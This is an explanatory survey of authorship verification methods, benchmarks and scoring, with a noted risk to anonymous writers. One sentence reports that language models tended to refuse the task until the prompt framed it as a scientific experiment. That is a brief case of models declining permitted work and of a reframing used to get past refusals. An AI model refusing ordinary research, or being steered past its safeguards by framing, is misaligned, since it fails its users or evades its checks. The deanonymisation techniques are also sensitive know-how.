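# Authorship verification from text pairs: how accurately models tell whether two texts share an author, and the risk to anonymous writers

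## The same-author question and how answers are scored

Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. It belongs to stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, and assumes that each person's habits with words, punctuation and sentence structure are consistent and distinctive enough to be recognizable in their writing. *On the State of the Art in Authorship Attribution and Authorship Verification* (Tyo, Dhingra and Lipton, 2022) lists uses of automated authorship analysis that include weighing evidence in court, finding hijacked social media accounts, detecting plagiarism and linking accounts that belong to one person. The same tools can expose people who have good reason to write anonymously, such as the journalists, dissidents and whistleblowers mentioned in *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups* (Brad, Manolache and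 colleagues, 2021).

### Verification and attribution

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text forensics. *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2020* (Kestemont, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2020) defines a verifier as an approximation to a function φ(D, d), where D is a set of texts by one known author and d is a text of doubtful origin. The function returns "true" if the author of D also wrote d, and "false" if not. The task is hardest when D holds a single text, which leaves the verifier only two texts to compare. Two texts form a same-author pair if one person wrote both, and a different-author pair if different people wrote them.

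Authorship attribution is the task of identifying who wrote a text, classically by choosing from a fixed list of candidates with known writing samples. A classifier for fifty candidates learns fifty classes and must be retrained to add another suspect. A verifier usually learns only two classes, "same author" and "different authors". Halvani, Winter and Graner (2019) point out in *Assessing the Applicability of Authorship Verification Methods* that such a classifier learns nothing about individual authors, only the similarities and differences that tend to mark the two kinds of pair. It can therefore judge people who are not in its training data, which Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, consider the method's main attraction for investigations with new suspects.

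Verification can also be used for attribution. One compares the anonymous text with a sample from each candidate and names the candidate whose pair scores highest, or nobody if every score is low. The "fundamental problem" in the title of *The "Fundamental Problem" of Authorship Attribution* (Koppel, Schler and colleagues, 2012) is the question of whether two texts share an author. Koppel and Winter, in *Determining if two documents are written by the same author*, say that almost any attribution problem reduces to this question. Halvani, Winter and Graner (2019), in *Unary and Binary Classification Approaches and their Implications for Authorship Verification*, stress that the option of naming nobody matters most when the true author may not be among the candidates. If the true author is missing, a method that must name someone will name the wrong person.

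A model trained to judge whether two texts share an author is less accurate at picking an author from a list of candidates than one trained to do so directly. Tyo and colleagues trained the same language model both ways and tested it on candidate lists from five datasets. On average, it named the right author 76.8% of the time when trained for attribution and 59.9% when trained for verification. On the one dataset where they trained the verifier on the different-author pairs that were hardest for it to tell apart, its accuracy rose from 67.2% to 72.4%, which closed part of the gap.

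Methods that verify text pairs well can still do poorly at finding an author's texts in a large collection. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 50 methods, none of them trained on the benchmark, on texts in ten languages. The best verifier scored a same-author pair above a different-author pair about 97% of the time. In a search of 21,808 candidate texts, the best method placed a text by the right author among its first five results for only 26% of queries. Search is harder because any of the thousands of texts by other people could score higher than the right one.

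### Labels from account names

Training a verifier takes many text pairs with known answers, and confirming authorship with each writer is impractical at that scale. Researchers instead use the account names on website posts as labels. They count two posts from one account as a same-author pair and two posts from different accounts as a different-author pair. Data sorted this way is called user-grouped data, and it needs no manual labeling.

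In *GerAV*, Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues (2026) built text pairs in the usual way. They collected 787,372 German posts by 120,538 Reddit users, filtered out likely bots, and kept only posts of at least 25 words and users with at least two posts. From each author they drew up to two same-author pairs and two different-author pairs, and they kept the two kinds equal in number. Their later corpus, AVShift, which they built from a German fan fiction site, allows up to five pairs of each kind per author, to stop the most active users from dominating. They also deleted sign-offs and user names from its texts, since a nickname at the end of a post would reveal who wrote it.

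No author in these corpora appears in both the training set and the test set. Otherwise a verifier could memorise the quirks of particular authors, and its test score would partly measure that memorisation. Brad and colleagues measured the effect by dividing PAN's fan fiction data in several ways. Their verifier scored 95.6 out of 100 on PAN's combined measure when the test authors and the fictional worlds they wrote about had also appeared in training, and 88.7 when both were new. The score of the system that won PAN's 2021 competition fell from 96.4 to 67.5, though Brad and colleagues suspect that a calibration step in that system explains some of the drop.

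Kestemont, Manjavacas and colleagues (2021), who organised the competition, took a milder view. In *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2021*, they concluded that unseen authors and unseen fictional worlds did not make the task inherently harder, at least within fan fiction. Brad and colleagues' result is the safer guide, because they kept the model designs fixed and changed only the division of the data, whereas the organisers compared one year's entrants with another's.

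Some of the free labels are wrong because accounts and people don't always match one to one. One person may post under several names, so a pair labelled "different authors" can have a single author. Several people may also share an account, so a pair labelled "same author" can have two. The first error is probably rarer. Even if every writer in a pool of 5,000 accounts had exactly two, a randomly chosen partner would be the writer's other account only about once in 5,000 draws. But every same-author pair drawn from a shared account is suspect. Brad and colleagues expect large datasets to absorb the noise, which is plausible for training. In a test set, a wrong label still penalizes a verifier for a correct answer, and a verifier that links one writer's two accounts, as anonymous writers fear, is marked wrong.

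### Style and topic

Because people return to their favourite subjects, a verifier that responds only to subject matter will look competent on a carelessly built test. Two posts about bicycle gears will share "cable", "cassette" and "derailleur" whoever wrote them, while one person's posts about bicycle gears and about a divorce may share hardly any distinctive words. *O2D2* (2021), the write-up of a PAN entry, therefore sorts pairs by topic as well as by author. Pairs by the same author on the same topic, or by different authors on different topics, are easy. The other two kinds, same author on different topics and different authors on the same topic, show whether a verifier is responding to style or to subject.

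Halvani and colleagues built a test using only the hard kinds of pairs, with same-author pairs from unrelated Reddit forums and different-author pairs from forums on the same topic. They ran twelve established methods on 60 such pairs. The best method was right on 32 and the worst on 21, which is below chance and what one would expect of a method that judges by topic. The test is small and the methods date from 2019 or earlier, but hardly any of them did better than chance.

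In ordinary data, the effect of topic is weaker but still visible. Kestemont and colleagues estimated how close in topic the two texts of each PAN 2020 test pair were, and found that the entrants' scores rose with topical closeness. Among different-author pairs, those that the entrants' combined verdict got wrong were closer in topic than those it got right. The organisers did not conclude that verifiers should ignore topic. A person tends to write about the same subjects, so a shared topic is some evidence of a shared author, and the mistake is to rely on it too much.

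Dataset builders try to limit topic cues when they choose pairs. In AVShift, two forum posts by one author must come from different threads, and two reviews must discuss different stories. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022) goes further and takes the different-author text from the same conversation, so that a model cannot use topic to tell the authors apart. Models trained on these pairs captured style more independently of content than models trained with looser topic control or none.

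Names are a related clue. Brad and colleagues found that their verifier relied on the names of fictional characters. When they replaced names with placeholders in the training data, its combined score rose from 67.0 to 72.6 on a very different set of texts, posts from a Reddit forum about the darknet.

### Scores, thresholds and measures

Most verifiers return a score, and a threshold turns the score into an answer. In PAN's competitions the score runs from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 means "same author", one below 0.5 means "different authors", and exactly 0.5 counts as declining to answer. Other researchers tune the threshold on a separate set of labelled pairs. Kiefer and colleagues choose the value that maximises the share of same-author pairs accepted plus the share of different-author pairs rejected. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed matches.

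Several measures need only the counts of right, wrong and missing answers. For example, a verifier might be given five same-author pairs and five different-author pairs, and leave one of each unanswered. Of the remaining same-author pairs, it accepts three (true positives, TP) and rejects one (a false negative, FN). Of the remaining different-author pairs, it rejects three (true negatives, TN) and accepts one (a false positive, FP). In the table, n is the number of pairs, C the number of correct answers and U the number of unanswered pairs. Precision, recall and F1 cover only the answered pairs, as in PAN's scoring.

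| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all pairs answered correctly | C / n | 0.60 |
| Precision | Share of "same author" answers that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.75 |
| Recall | Share of same-author pairs found | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.75 |
| F1 | Average of precision and recall that drops if either is low | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.75 |
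| c@1 | Accuracy with part credit for unanswered pairs | (C + U × C / n) / n | 0.72 |
| F0.5u | F-measure that favours precision and counts unanswered pairs as missed matches | 1.25 TP / (1.25 TP + 0.25 (FN + U) + FP) | 0.68 |

The verifier answers six of the ten pairs correctly and leaves two unanswered, so each unanswered pair earns a credit of 0.6. Its c@1 score is therefore (6 + 2 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.72. Guessing on the two unanswered pairs by coin toss would get one right on average, for a slightly lower score of 0.70. According to PAN's *Authorship Verification 2015* (2015), c@1 equals accuracy when the verifier answers every pair.

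*Generalizing Unmasking for Short Texts* (Bevendorff, Stein and colleagues, 2019) introduced F0.5u because c@1 treats both kinds of error alike, while in a criminal case a false match can mean a wrongful conviction. At its strictest setting, the paper's verifier answered only about 11 of 80 test pairs, and every "same author" verdict was correct. When it had to answer all 80, precision fell to 0.83, but F0.5u rose from 0.42 to 0.76 because the measure penalises unanswered pairs, even though it was designed to favour caution.

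Other measures use the scores themselves. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen same-author pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-author pair; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which is why Tyo and colleagues prefer it for comparing verifiers. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a verifier accepts different-author pairs as often as it rejects same-author pairs. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the score and the truth, with 1 for "same" and 0 for "different". A score of 0.9 gives a squared distance of 0.01 for a same-author pair and 0.81 for a different-author pair. PAN reports one minus the Brier score, so that higher is better on all its measures.

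A high AUC does not guarantee good decisions. On 660 pairs of chat logs, one method in the comparison by Halvani and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.992, yet its built-in decision rule accepted only 197 of the 330 same-author pairs. They regard AUC as meaningless for a method with a fixed rule, since the user sees only the decisions, not the ranking.

F1 needs the most care because a verifier can score above 0.5 without using the texts. If it answers "same author" for every pair in a balanced test, its precision is 0.5, because half of its answers are right, and its recall is 1, because it misses no match. Its F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. In the Reddit test above, one of the twelve methods answered "same author" on all 60 pairs and was right on 30. Its accuracy was 0.50 and its AUC 0.456, but its F1 would have been 0.67.

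The F1 floor depends on the share p of same-author pairs, because a model that always answers "same author" scores 2p / (1 + p). PAN's 2020 test set held 10,000 same-author and 6,900 different-author pairs, so its floor is 0.74. An F1 of 0.75 is therefore barely above the floor on that test, but meaningfully above it on a balanced one, where the floor is 0.67. The scoring definitions have also varied. According to *Authorship Verification based on Compression-Models* (2017), PAN's 2013 competition computed recall as correct answers over all problems and precision as correct answers over all answers given. Under those definitions, always answering "same author" on a balanced test scores only 0.5.

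Precision also depends on the share of pairs that are true matches. That share is half in a balanced test but almost zero in a search through thousands of accounts, so precision measured in the test does not apply to the search.

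## How methods compare two texts

Verification methods differ in what they measure and in how many labelled pairs they need. Most early methods counted words and letters. Later methods used neural networks, which learn what to measure from examples, and the newest use large language models.

### Counting features

The oldest approach counts small, habitual features of writing. Function words such as "the", "of" and "but" serve grammar, so they appear in texts on any topic. Character n-grams are runs of n consecutive characters. For example, "walking" contains the 3-grams "wal", "alk", "lki", "kin" and "ing". Counts of n-grams capture word endings, punctuation and misspellings, and they work in any language without a dictionary or a grammar. *Authorship Attribution* (Koppel, Schler and Argamon, 2013) compared feature sets on emails, novels and blog posts, and found that large sets of simple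 features like these beat small sets of sophisticated ones.

Weerasinghe and Greenstadt (2020), in *Feature Vector Difference based Neural Network and Logistic Regression Models*, describe a program that turns each text into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The list covers character n-grams of one to six characters, 179 function words, 31 special characters, word lengths, sequences of three parts of speech and the make-up of noun and verb phrases. The program then subtracts one text's list from the other's and drops the minus signs, so the order of the texts doesn't affect the result. A classifier uses only these differences to judge whether the texts share an author.

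Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, multiplies each difference between the two texts' features by a weight and adds the results to a constant. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts the sum, z, into a probability. Training picks the weights that bring p close to 1 for same-author pairs and close to 0 for different-author pairs. The invented example below has three features, each counted per 100 words, and a constant of 2.0.

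| Feature | Text A | Text B | Difference | Weight | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 3-gram "ing" | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| Commas | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | −0.8 | −2.4 |

The sum is z = 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.6 − 2.4 = −1.5, which gives p = 0.18 and the answer "different authors". If text A had 4.5 commas per 100 words instead of 7, the comma difference would shrink to 0.5 and contribute only −0.4. Then z would be 0.5, p would be 0.62, and the answer would change to "same author". The last column also explains the result, because it shows that the comma difference decided the answer. A table with thousands of features is unwieldy, but anyone can still print and check it.

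Subtracting one text's feature values from the other's loses information about how unusual a shared habit is. The difference in semicolon rate is zero both when neither writer uses semicolons and when both use them at the same very high rate. The classifier receives the same number in both cases, although a shared unusual habit is much stronger evidence of a single author than a shared common one.

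Topic is a bigger problem. The 4-gram "erai" comes from "derailleur", so a verifier that counts it is partly measuring whether a text is about bicycles. In *A Step Towards Interpretable Authorship Verification*, Halvani, Graner and Regev (2020) therefore built TAVeer, a verifier that uses only punctuation and a fixed list of topic-neutral words and phrases. TAVeer masks a topic word that stands between neutral ones, so "So that's the way it goes" yields the pattern "that's the #". A companion procedure shows which features contributed to a given verdict. TAVeer beat ten other methods on two of four datasets, with a best accuracy of 84%, and came close to the strongest on the other two. Leaving out topic therefore sacrificed little accuracy and made the verdict easier to defend.

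Counting takes little computing power but needs long texts. In a 50-word post, one extra comma raises the comma rate by 2 per 100 words, which is more than most real differences between writers. Weerasinghe and Greenstadt had about 4,800 words and punctuation marks per text and trained their logistic regression on a dataset of 52,590 pairs. Their entry came second at PAN in 2020, behind a neural network. Counting has since become the baseline for newer methods. Kiefer and colleagues included a character n-gram model with logistic regression in their 2026 German comparison.

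### Unmasking

A difference between two texts doesn't prove that two people wrote them. Koppel, Schler and Bonchek-Dokow (2007), in *Measuring Differentiability*, demonstrate this with Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The House of the Seven Gables*. They trained classifiers to tell passages of the novel from passages by Herman Melville, James Fenimore Cooper and Hawthorne himself, using only the 250 most frequent words. Accuracy was above 98% against all three. A handful of words accounted for the separation from Hawthorne's other work. For example, "he" is more frequent in *The Scarlet Letter*, and "she" in *Gables*.

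Unmasking dates from 2004, when Koppel and Schler, in *Authorship Verification as a One-Class Classification Problem*, proposed measuring how deep such a difference goes. The method removes the most telling words and checks how quickly the two texts become hard to tell apart:

1. Cut both texts into chunks of at least 500 words.
2. Train a classifier to tell one text's chunks from the other's by their 250 most frequent words, and measure its accuracy on chunks held back from training.
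3. Delete the six most useful words, three pointing to each text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about ten times, recording the accuracy each time.
5. Pass the resulting curve to a second classifier, trained on curves from pairs with known answers.

The hypothesis behind the method is that one person's books differ in only a few words, because of their plots, their genres or the years between them, whereas two people's books differ in many. Removing those few words should therefore make two books by one author hard to tell apart. The results for *Gables* fit this hypothesis, as accuracy dropped steeply when it was compared with Hawthorne's other work and slowly when it was compared with the other two authors' work.

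Koppel and colleagues tested the method on 21 nineteenth-century books by ten authors. It accepted 19 of 20 same-author combinations and rejected 181 of 189 different-author ones, for an accuracy of 95.7%. An off-the-shelf method that learned only from the suspected author's own books accepted 6 of the 20. The sample is small, and the 20 combinations produce only 13 distinct curves, because an author with exactly two books produces the same comparison twice. Some errors are understandable, such as attributing Charlotte Brontë's *The Professor* to each of her sisters.

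An analyst can explain the verdict fairly easily by showing the curve and listing the deleted words. Unmasking needs only modest computing power, but it requires book-length texts. A 500-word post is a single chunk, which leaves nothing to train on, and Koppel, Schler and Argamon said in 2013 that unmasking doesn't work on short documents. Bevendorff and colleagues' 2019 version for shorter texts kept its precision high mainly by leaving most pairs undecided.

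### The impostors method

Koppel and Winter's impostors method for short texts checks whether two texts resemble each other more than either resembles texts by other people. A similarity score of, say, 0.6 between two posts means little by itself, because whether it is high depends on their length, genre and topic.

Koppel and colleagues describe a version for two 500-word blog posts, X and Y:

1. Find the 250 posts most similar to Y in a very large collection of blogs, and pick 25 of them at random as "impostors".
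2. Choose a random subset of the features, here character 4-grams.
3. Check whether Y is more similar to X than every impostor is, judging by the chosen features alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a hundred times with fresh random subsets.
5. Answer "same author" if Y comes out on top at least 11 times.

If Y were no closer to X than the impostors are, it would win about one trial in 26, so the threshold is nearly three times the win rate expected by chance. The random subsets matter because a coincidental similarity usually involves only a few features. Two posts that share the word "derailleur" look much more alike when the subset includes that word's 4-grams than when it doesn't. An author's habits are spread across many features, so they still show up when the subset changes. Unmasking relies on the same idea.

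Koppel and Winter's method classified 87.3% of 1,000 test pairs correctly. Buz's seminar summary of their paper, in *Who wrote the web?*, gives lower accuracies of about 80% for a trained classifier and about 70% for plain cosine similarity.

Seidman (2013), in *Authorship Verification Using the Impostors Method*, collected impostors by searching the web for random groups of three to five words from a few sample documents and keeping the first ten results. This lets the method run in any language, but the right threshold varied widely. Y had to win 70% of trials in English, 84% in Greek and only 35% in Spanish. Accuracy in Spanish, where the settings were tuned on very few documents, fell from 100% in training to 60% in PAN's 2013 test.

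The impostors method needs no large training set and almost no computing, but it depends on well-chosen impostors. If the disputed texts are legal letters and the impostors are blog posts, any two legal letters will look like the work of one person. The method reports how often the two texts matched each other better than they matched the impostors, but not which writing habits they share. Neural networks have replaced it in large-scale tests, though literary scholars still use it. Eder (2018), in *Authorship verification with the package stylo*, added it to a popular stylometry program and mentions its use on the disputed writings of Julius Caesar.

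### Siamese networks and style embeddings

A Siamese network learns its features, whereas people choose them in all the methods above. It passes each text through a copy of the same neural network, with identical weights, which turns the text into a list of numbers. A final step compares the two lists. *Siamese Networks for Large-Scale Author Identification* (Saedi and Dras, 2019) traces the design to a 1994 system for checking signatures. One version in the paper multiplies the absolute difference between each pair of numbers by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. This is the logistic regression described above, applied to learned features instead of counted ones.

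The list of numbers is called an embedding, or a style embedding when training has arranged for texts by one author to lie close together. The training usually uses a contrastive loss, a penalty that the network learns to make small. Tyo, Dhingra and Lipton (2021), in *Siamese BERT for Authorship Verification*, give a common form:

L = ½ [ y · d² + (1 − y) · max(m − d, 0)² ]

Here d is the distance between the two embeddings, y is 1 for a same-author pair and 0 for a different-author pair, and m is a margin. With m = 1, a same-author pair at distance 0.4 has a loss of 0.08, and training pulls the embeddings closer together. A different-author pair at the same distance has a loss of 0.18, and training pushes the embeddings apart. Different-author pairs more than 1 apart have zero loss, so training doesn't push them further apart.

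AdHominem, the network that won PAN's 2020 competition, is trained with a version of contrastive loss that has two margins. Boenninghoff, Rupp and colleagues (2020) explain in *Deep Bayes Factor Scoring for Authorship Verification* that same-author pairs closer than the lower margin add nothing to the loss, so the network doesn't have to map everything one person writes to the same point. Different-author pairs farther apart than the higher margin also add nothing, and the decision threshold lies halfway between the two margins. The network builds each embedding in stages, from characters to words to sentences to the whole document, which lets it register prefixes, suffixes and spelling errors.

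AdHominem's 2020 version also replaced the plain distance with a Bayes factor:

score = log [ p(v₁, v₂ | same author) / p(v₁, v₂ | different authors) ]

The formula treats each embedding as an author's style plus noise from topic and circumstances. Training estimates how much styles vary between authors and how much one author's texts vary among themselves. Unlike subtraction, the formula accounts for how common a style is. Matching embeddings near the average are weak evidence of a shared author because many people write that way, so they raise the score less than matching embeddings far from the average.

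Tyo and colleagues built their network on BERT, a pretrained language model, and trained it for three days on eight graphics processors. They split up PAN's 275,565 pairs and recombined the texts, which made about 76 billion training pairs possible. The network scored 0.715 on PAN's combined score, barely above the 0.706 of a baseline that compared counts of character 4-grams. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the network used only the opening of each text. When they ran it over every part of the text and averaged the embeddings, the score didn't improve and the time per pair rose from 1.5 to 9.8 seconds.

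Later embeddings have drawn on larger and more varied data. LUAR, which Rafael Rivera-Soto and colleagues introduced in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (2021), is the usual reference point. *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) describes several successors. STAR trains with many more texts at a time, so the network must distinguish each author from more others. StyleDistance trains on artificial near-paraphrases that differ in 40 known features of style. A multilingual model from 2025 randomly masks words that carry meaning. The last two try to keep topic out of the embedding, but Miralles-González and colleagues doubt that style and content can be fully separated.

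Once both texts have embeddings, a verifier can compare them by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching numbers divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and for (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0. What counts as a high score differs between embedding methods, so each needs its own threshold. Suppose that a verifier accepts 70% of same-author pairs and rejects 90% of different-author pairs at a threshold of 0.80, but accepts 85% and rejects 80% at 0.70. Kiefer and colleagues' rule of maximising the sum of the two shares would choose 0.70, where the sum is 1.65 rather than 1.60. The rule treats a false match and a missed match as equally bad, so an investigator who fears accusing the wrong person should set a higher threshold.

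The main advantage of embeddings is speed. Ten thousand texts contain nearly 50 million pairs, but a network has to process each text only once, and comparing the stored embeddings takes almost no computation. Embeddings therefore suit searches of whole websites. However, they need many labelled texts for training and are less accurate on languages missing from the training data.

AdHominem's main weakness is that its decisions are hard to explain. Boenninghoff and colleagues can highlight the words and sentences to which the network gives the most weight, but they concede that the features it learns don't correspond to nameable writing habits. The highlights therefore show which phrases influenced the decision, but not which features of those phrases mattered.

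### Prompting and fine-tuning language models

Large language models are trained on so much text that they can be asked directly whether two texts share an author. Kiefer and colleagues used a short prompt that presents the two texts and asks for "Yes" or "No". For models whose output probabilities are available, the score is the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No". The method needs no training pairs, but setting a threshold still requires some labelled examples.

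In 2024, Baixiang Huang, Canyu Chen and Kai Shu introduced linguistically informed prompting, which adds instructions to the prompt, and found that with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it could beat traditional methods that had training data. Kiefer and colleagues' adaptation tells the model to disregard topic, examine phrasal verbs, modal verbs, punctuation, rare words, affixes, quantities, humour, sarcasm and misspellings, and then reason step by step. The prompt opens by describing the task as a scientific experiment, because models otherwise tended to refuse.

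Later results are less encouraging. On 480 German pairs, GPT-5 did better with the short prompt than with the linguistic one, and translating the instructions into German helped only slightly. Miralles-González and colleagues tried the linguistic prompt on a much smaller, 24-billion-parameter model and got an average F1 of 0.30 over eleven tests. Their F1 appears to average the scores for the two classes, in which case a model that always gives the same answer would get 0.33 on a balanced test. A small model may follow such instructions badly. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

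A prompted model writes out reasons for its verdict, which other neural networks don't do, but those reasons may not describe what produced the verdict. A court or an editor would have to check each claim, such as one about comma habits, against the texts. Unless the model runs locally, the user also has to send the texts to an outside company, which is awkward when they are police evidence.

Fine-tuning trains the model on labelled pairs instead of instructing it. Retraining billions of weights takes a lot of computation, so Kiefer and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, 4,000 by 128 and 128 by 4,000, and adds their product to the original. This reduces the number of trained values from 16 million to about 1 million. Their longest training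 run, for Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, took four hours and 40 minutes on data-centre graphics processors. They did not need to search for a threshold, because the trained model's answer is whichever of "Yes" and "No" is more probable.

The best fine-tuned model, trained on 80,000 pairs, beat GPT-5 by 0.08 in F1 on the 480 pairs. Using an eighth of the training set lowered its F1 only from 0.83 to 0.79. With 5,000 pairs F1 was 0.71, and with 2,500 it was 0.52, well below the 0.67 baseline for a balanced test. Fine-tuning therefore seems to need at least several thousand pairs in the right language. Performance also drops when the training and test languages differ. A model trained on English tweets scored 0.70 on German ones, against 0.82 for a model trained on German.

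The version trained on a mix of short posts and long profiles was best on texts of up to about 100 words, and a version trained only on long profiles was better beyond that. Fine-tuned models give no reasons for their verdicts, which Kiefer and colleagues list among the main limitations. They point to work that trains models to produce a verdict and an explanation together, though the explanation is not guaranteed to be the real reason for the verdict. The model must also run once for every pair, so comparing 10,000 texts with one another would take nearly 50 million runs. A sensible search would use embeddings to find a few candidates and a fine-tuned model to check them.

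### Style transfer as a test of authorship

A language model assigns a probability to each next token, and those probabilities can measure style without any authorship labels. Miralles-González and colleagues published a method in October 2025 that works this way. To compare texts A and B, it proceeds as follows:

1. Ask a language model to rewrite both texts in a neutral style, keeping their meaning.
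2. Give a language model the neutral A followed by the real A, as an example of turning neutral prose into a particular style.
3. Add the neutral B, and record the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) that the model assigns to the real text of B.
4. Swap the texts, repeat, and average the two results.

The neutral version of B supplies the content, so mostly style is left to predict. If A's author also wrote B, the example of A's style should make B's wording easier to predict.

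The raw log-probability of B after an example from A can't be compared directly with a threshold, because some texts are easier to predict than others whoever wrote them. The simpler of two corrections subtracts the log-probability of B without any example, but short texts then score too high because the example helps most with the first few tokens. The better correction replaces A with other people's texts, called anchors, and subtracts the highest log-probability of B that any of them produces. Suppose the average log-probability per token of B is −2.00 after an example from A and −2.15 after the best anchor. The corrected score is +0.15, meaning that A makes each token of B about 16% more probable on average than the best anchor does. This correction uses the same idea as the impostors method, but with a language model instead of counted features.

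The study compared its method with embeddings and prompts on PAN's fan fiction tests and on nine tests of whether neighbouring paragraphs share an author. The figures are F1 scores, and the style-transfer and prompting rows give results from a model with 24 billion parameters.

| Method | Average of 11 tests | Fan fiction, PAN 2020 | Reddit, strictest topic control, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style transfer with ten anchors | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
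| Style transfer without anchors | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| STAR embedding | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| LUAR embedding (better of two versions) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Embedding from *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| PromptAV, another prompting method | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Linguistic prompt | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Style transfer with anchors had the best average. Its lead over LUAR was widest on the fan fiction, and its lead over STAR was widest on the Reddit test with the strictest topic control. On that Reddit test, the embedding trained against topic cues scored almost as well as style transfer, despite a lower average. Several embeddings beat style transfer on two of the three Reddit tests from 2023. Style transfer's average rose with model size, from 0.67 with 1 billion parameters to 0.72 with 8 billion and 0.75 with 24 billion.

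The comparison isn't quite even. The embedding models are far smaller, but they were trained on labelled data, possibly including some from the test domains, while style transfer used only 2,000 labelled pairs to set its threshold.

In attribution, all the scores concern the same anonymous text, so the style-transfer method needs no anchors. On PAN's 2019 English fan fiction, it named the right author 89% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 76% for STAR. Its advantage was larger in other languages. In Spanish, style transfer scored 74% and the best embedding 35%, which fits the idea that a general language model can already handle many languages, while an embedding works mainly in those it was trained on. On corporate emails, every method scored under 24%.

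The main obstacle to using the method in practice is finding suitable anchors. The paper took them from the same dataset as the test pairs, which it acknowledges an investigator usually couldn't do. It suggests using an embedding to find anchors but doesn't test this. The method also takes a lot of computation, since ten anchors require 22 scoring runs per pair, plus the rewriting of both texts. Using one anchor would reduce the computation and keep much of the benefit. The verdict is only a number, which explains little, and the paper considers embeddings easier to interpret.

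### One model per author

Another method is to train a small model on everything a writer has published, rather than show a large model one example of their style. The idea predates modern language models. Prediction by partial matching, a compression technique, builds a statistical model of one text's character sequences and measures how well that model predicts the other text. PAN's 2015 winner used a neural network that shared most of its parameters between authors but had a separate output layer for each.

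In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. The models share the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but are much smaller and start from random weights, so one author's books are their only training data. Each model had 643,041 tokens of training text, several novels' worth, with one book held back. Training stopped when the loss, which is minus the average log-probability per token, fell to 3.0, meaning the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 5%. The researchers then measured every model's loss on every held-back book and attributed each book to the author whose model had the lowest loss.

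The attribution was correct for all eight authors in all ten repetitions, which used different held-back books and samples. Most models separated their own author's book from the others after one or two passes through the training data, while Twain's took 77. The loss can also be used to measure the distance between two authors, by averaging how much worse each author's model predicts the other's books than its own author's.

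Publishers originally credited the fifteenth Oz book to L. Frank Baum, the creator of the series, but scholars now attribute it to his successor, Ruth Plumly Thompson. A model trained on Thompson's Oz books predicted the disputed book better than one trained on Baum's. Comparing the two models' predictions also identified the right author for books set outside Oz, so the method wasn't relying only on the familiar setting.

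To find out what the models had learned, Stropkay and colleagues retrained them with parts of the text hidden. The models could still reliably distinguish six of the eight authors without function words, five with only function words, and three when each word was replaced by its part of speech. Much of the signal therefore comes from vocabulary, which reflects both style and subject matter. Eight novelists of different periods and interests are easy to separate by subject alone, so authors who write about the same things would be a harder test.

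The method also achieved its perfect accuracy on an easier task than verification. The true author is always among the eight candidates, so the method only has to pick the one with the lowest loss. Deciding whether a single suspect wrote a text would require a threshold on the loss, which the study doesn't set. The method also couldn't be used on two forum posts, because 200 words is too little text to train a model on. Like unmasking, it suits disputes over books by authors with a large body of surviving work.

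## Results from shared competitions

Accuracy figures from two papers are hard to compare when each uses its own data, since one set of pairs may be easier. The PAN competitions avoid this by scoring every team on the same hidden pairs. Teams submit software instead of answers, and the organisers run it, so they can also run an old entry on new data years later.

A system can score much lower on a competition's hidden pairs than on pairs its developers set aside from the training data. In 2020 one team's system got an overall score of 0.963 on the team's own held-out pairs. Kestemont and colleagues report that it scored 0.685 on the official test, below a simple baseline.

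Even a fair ranking is based on one collection of texts, so it doesn't give the error rate for a writer outside it. PAN's results changed drastically when the organisers changed the kind of text.

### The first rounds, 2013 to 2015

PAN first ran a verification task in 2013, when each problem had one questioned text and up to ten texts by a known author. For 2014, according to PAN's *Authorship Verification 2014* (2014), the organisers cut the maximum to five known texts, made same-author and different-author problems equally common, and began ranking entries by AUC and c@1. The 2014 data covered essays, reviews, novels and opinion articles in Dutch, English, Greek and Spanish. In 2015 the known and questioned texts could also differ in topic or genre.

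Scores were moderate in the 2014 and 2015 competitions. In 2014, the winners on English novels and essays each had an AUC and a c@1 between 0.71 and 0.73, on 200 problems per genre. The 2015 winner reached an AUC of 0.81 and a c@1 of 0.76 on 500 English problems, with texts of about 500 words.

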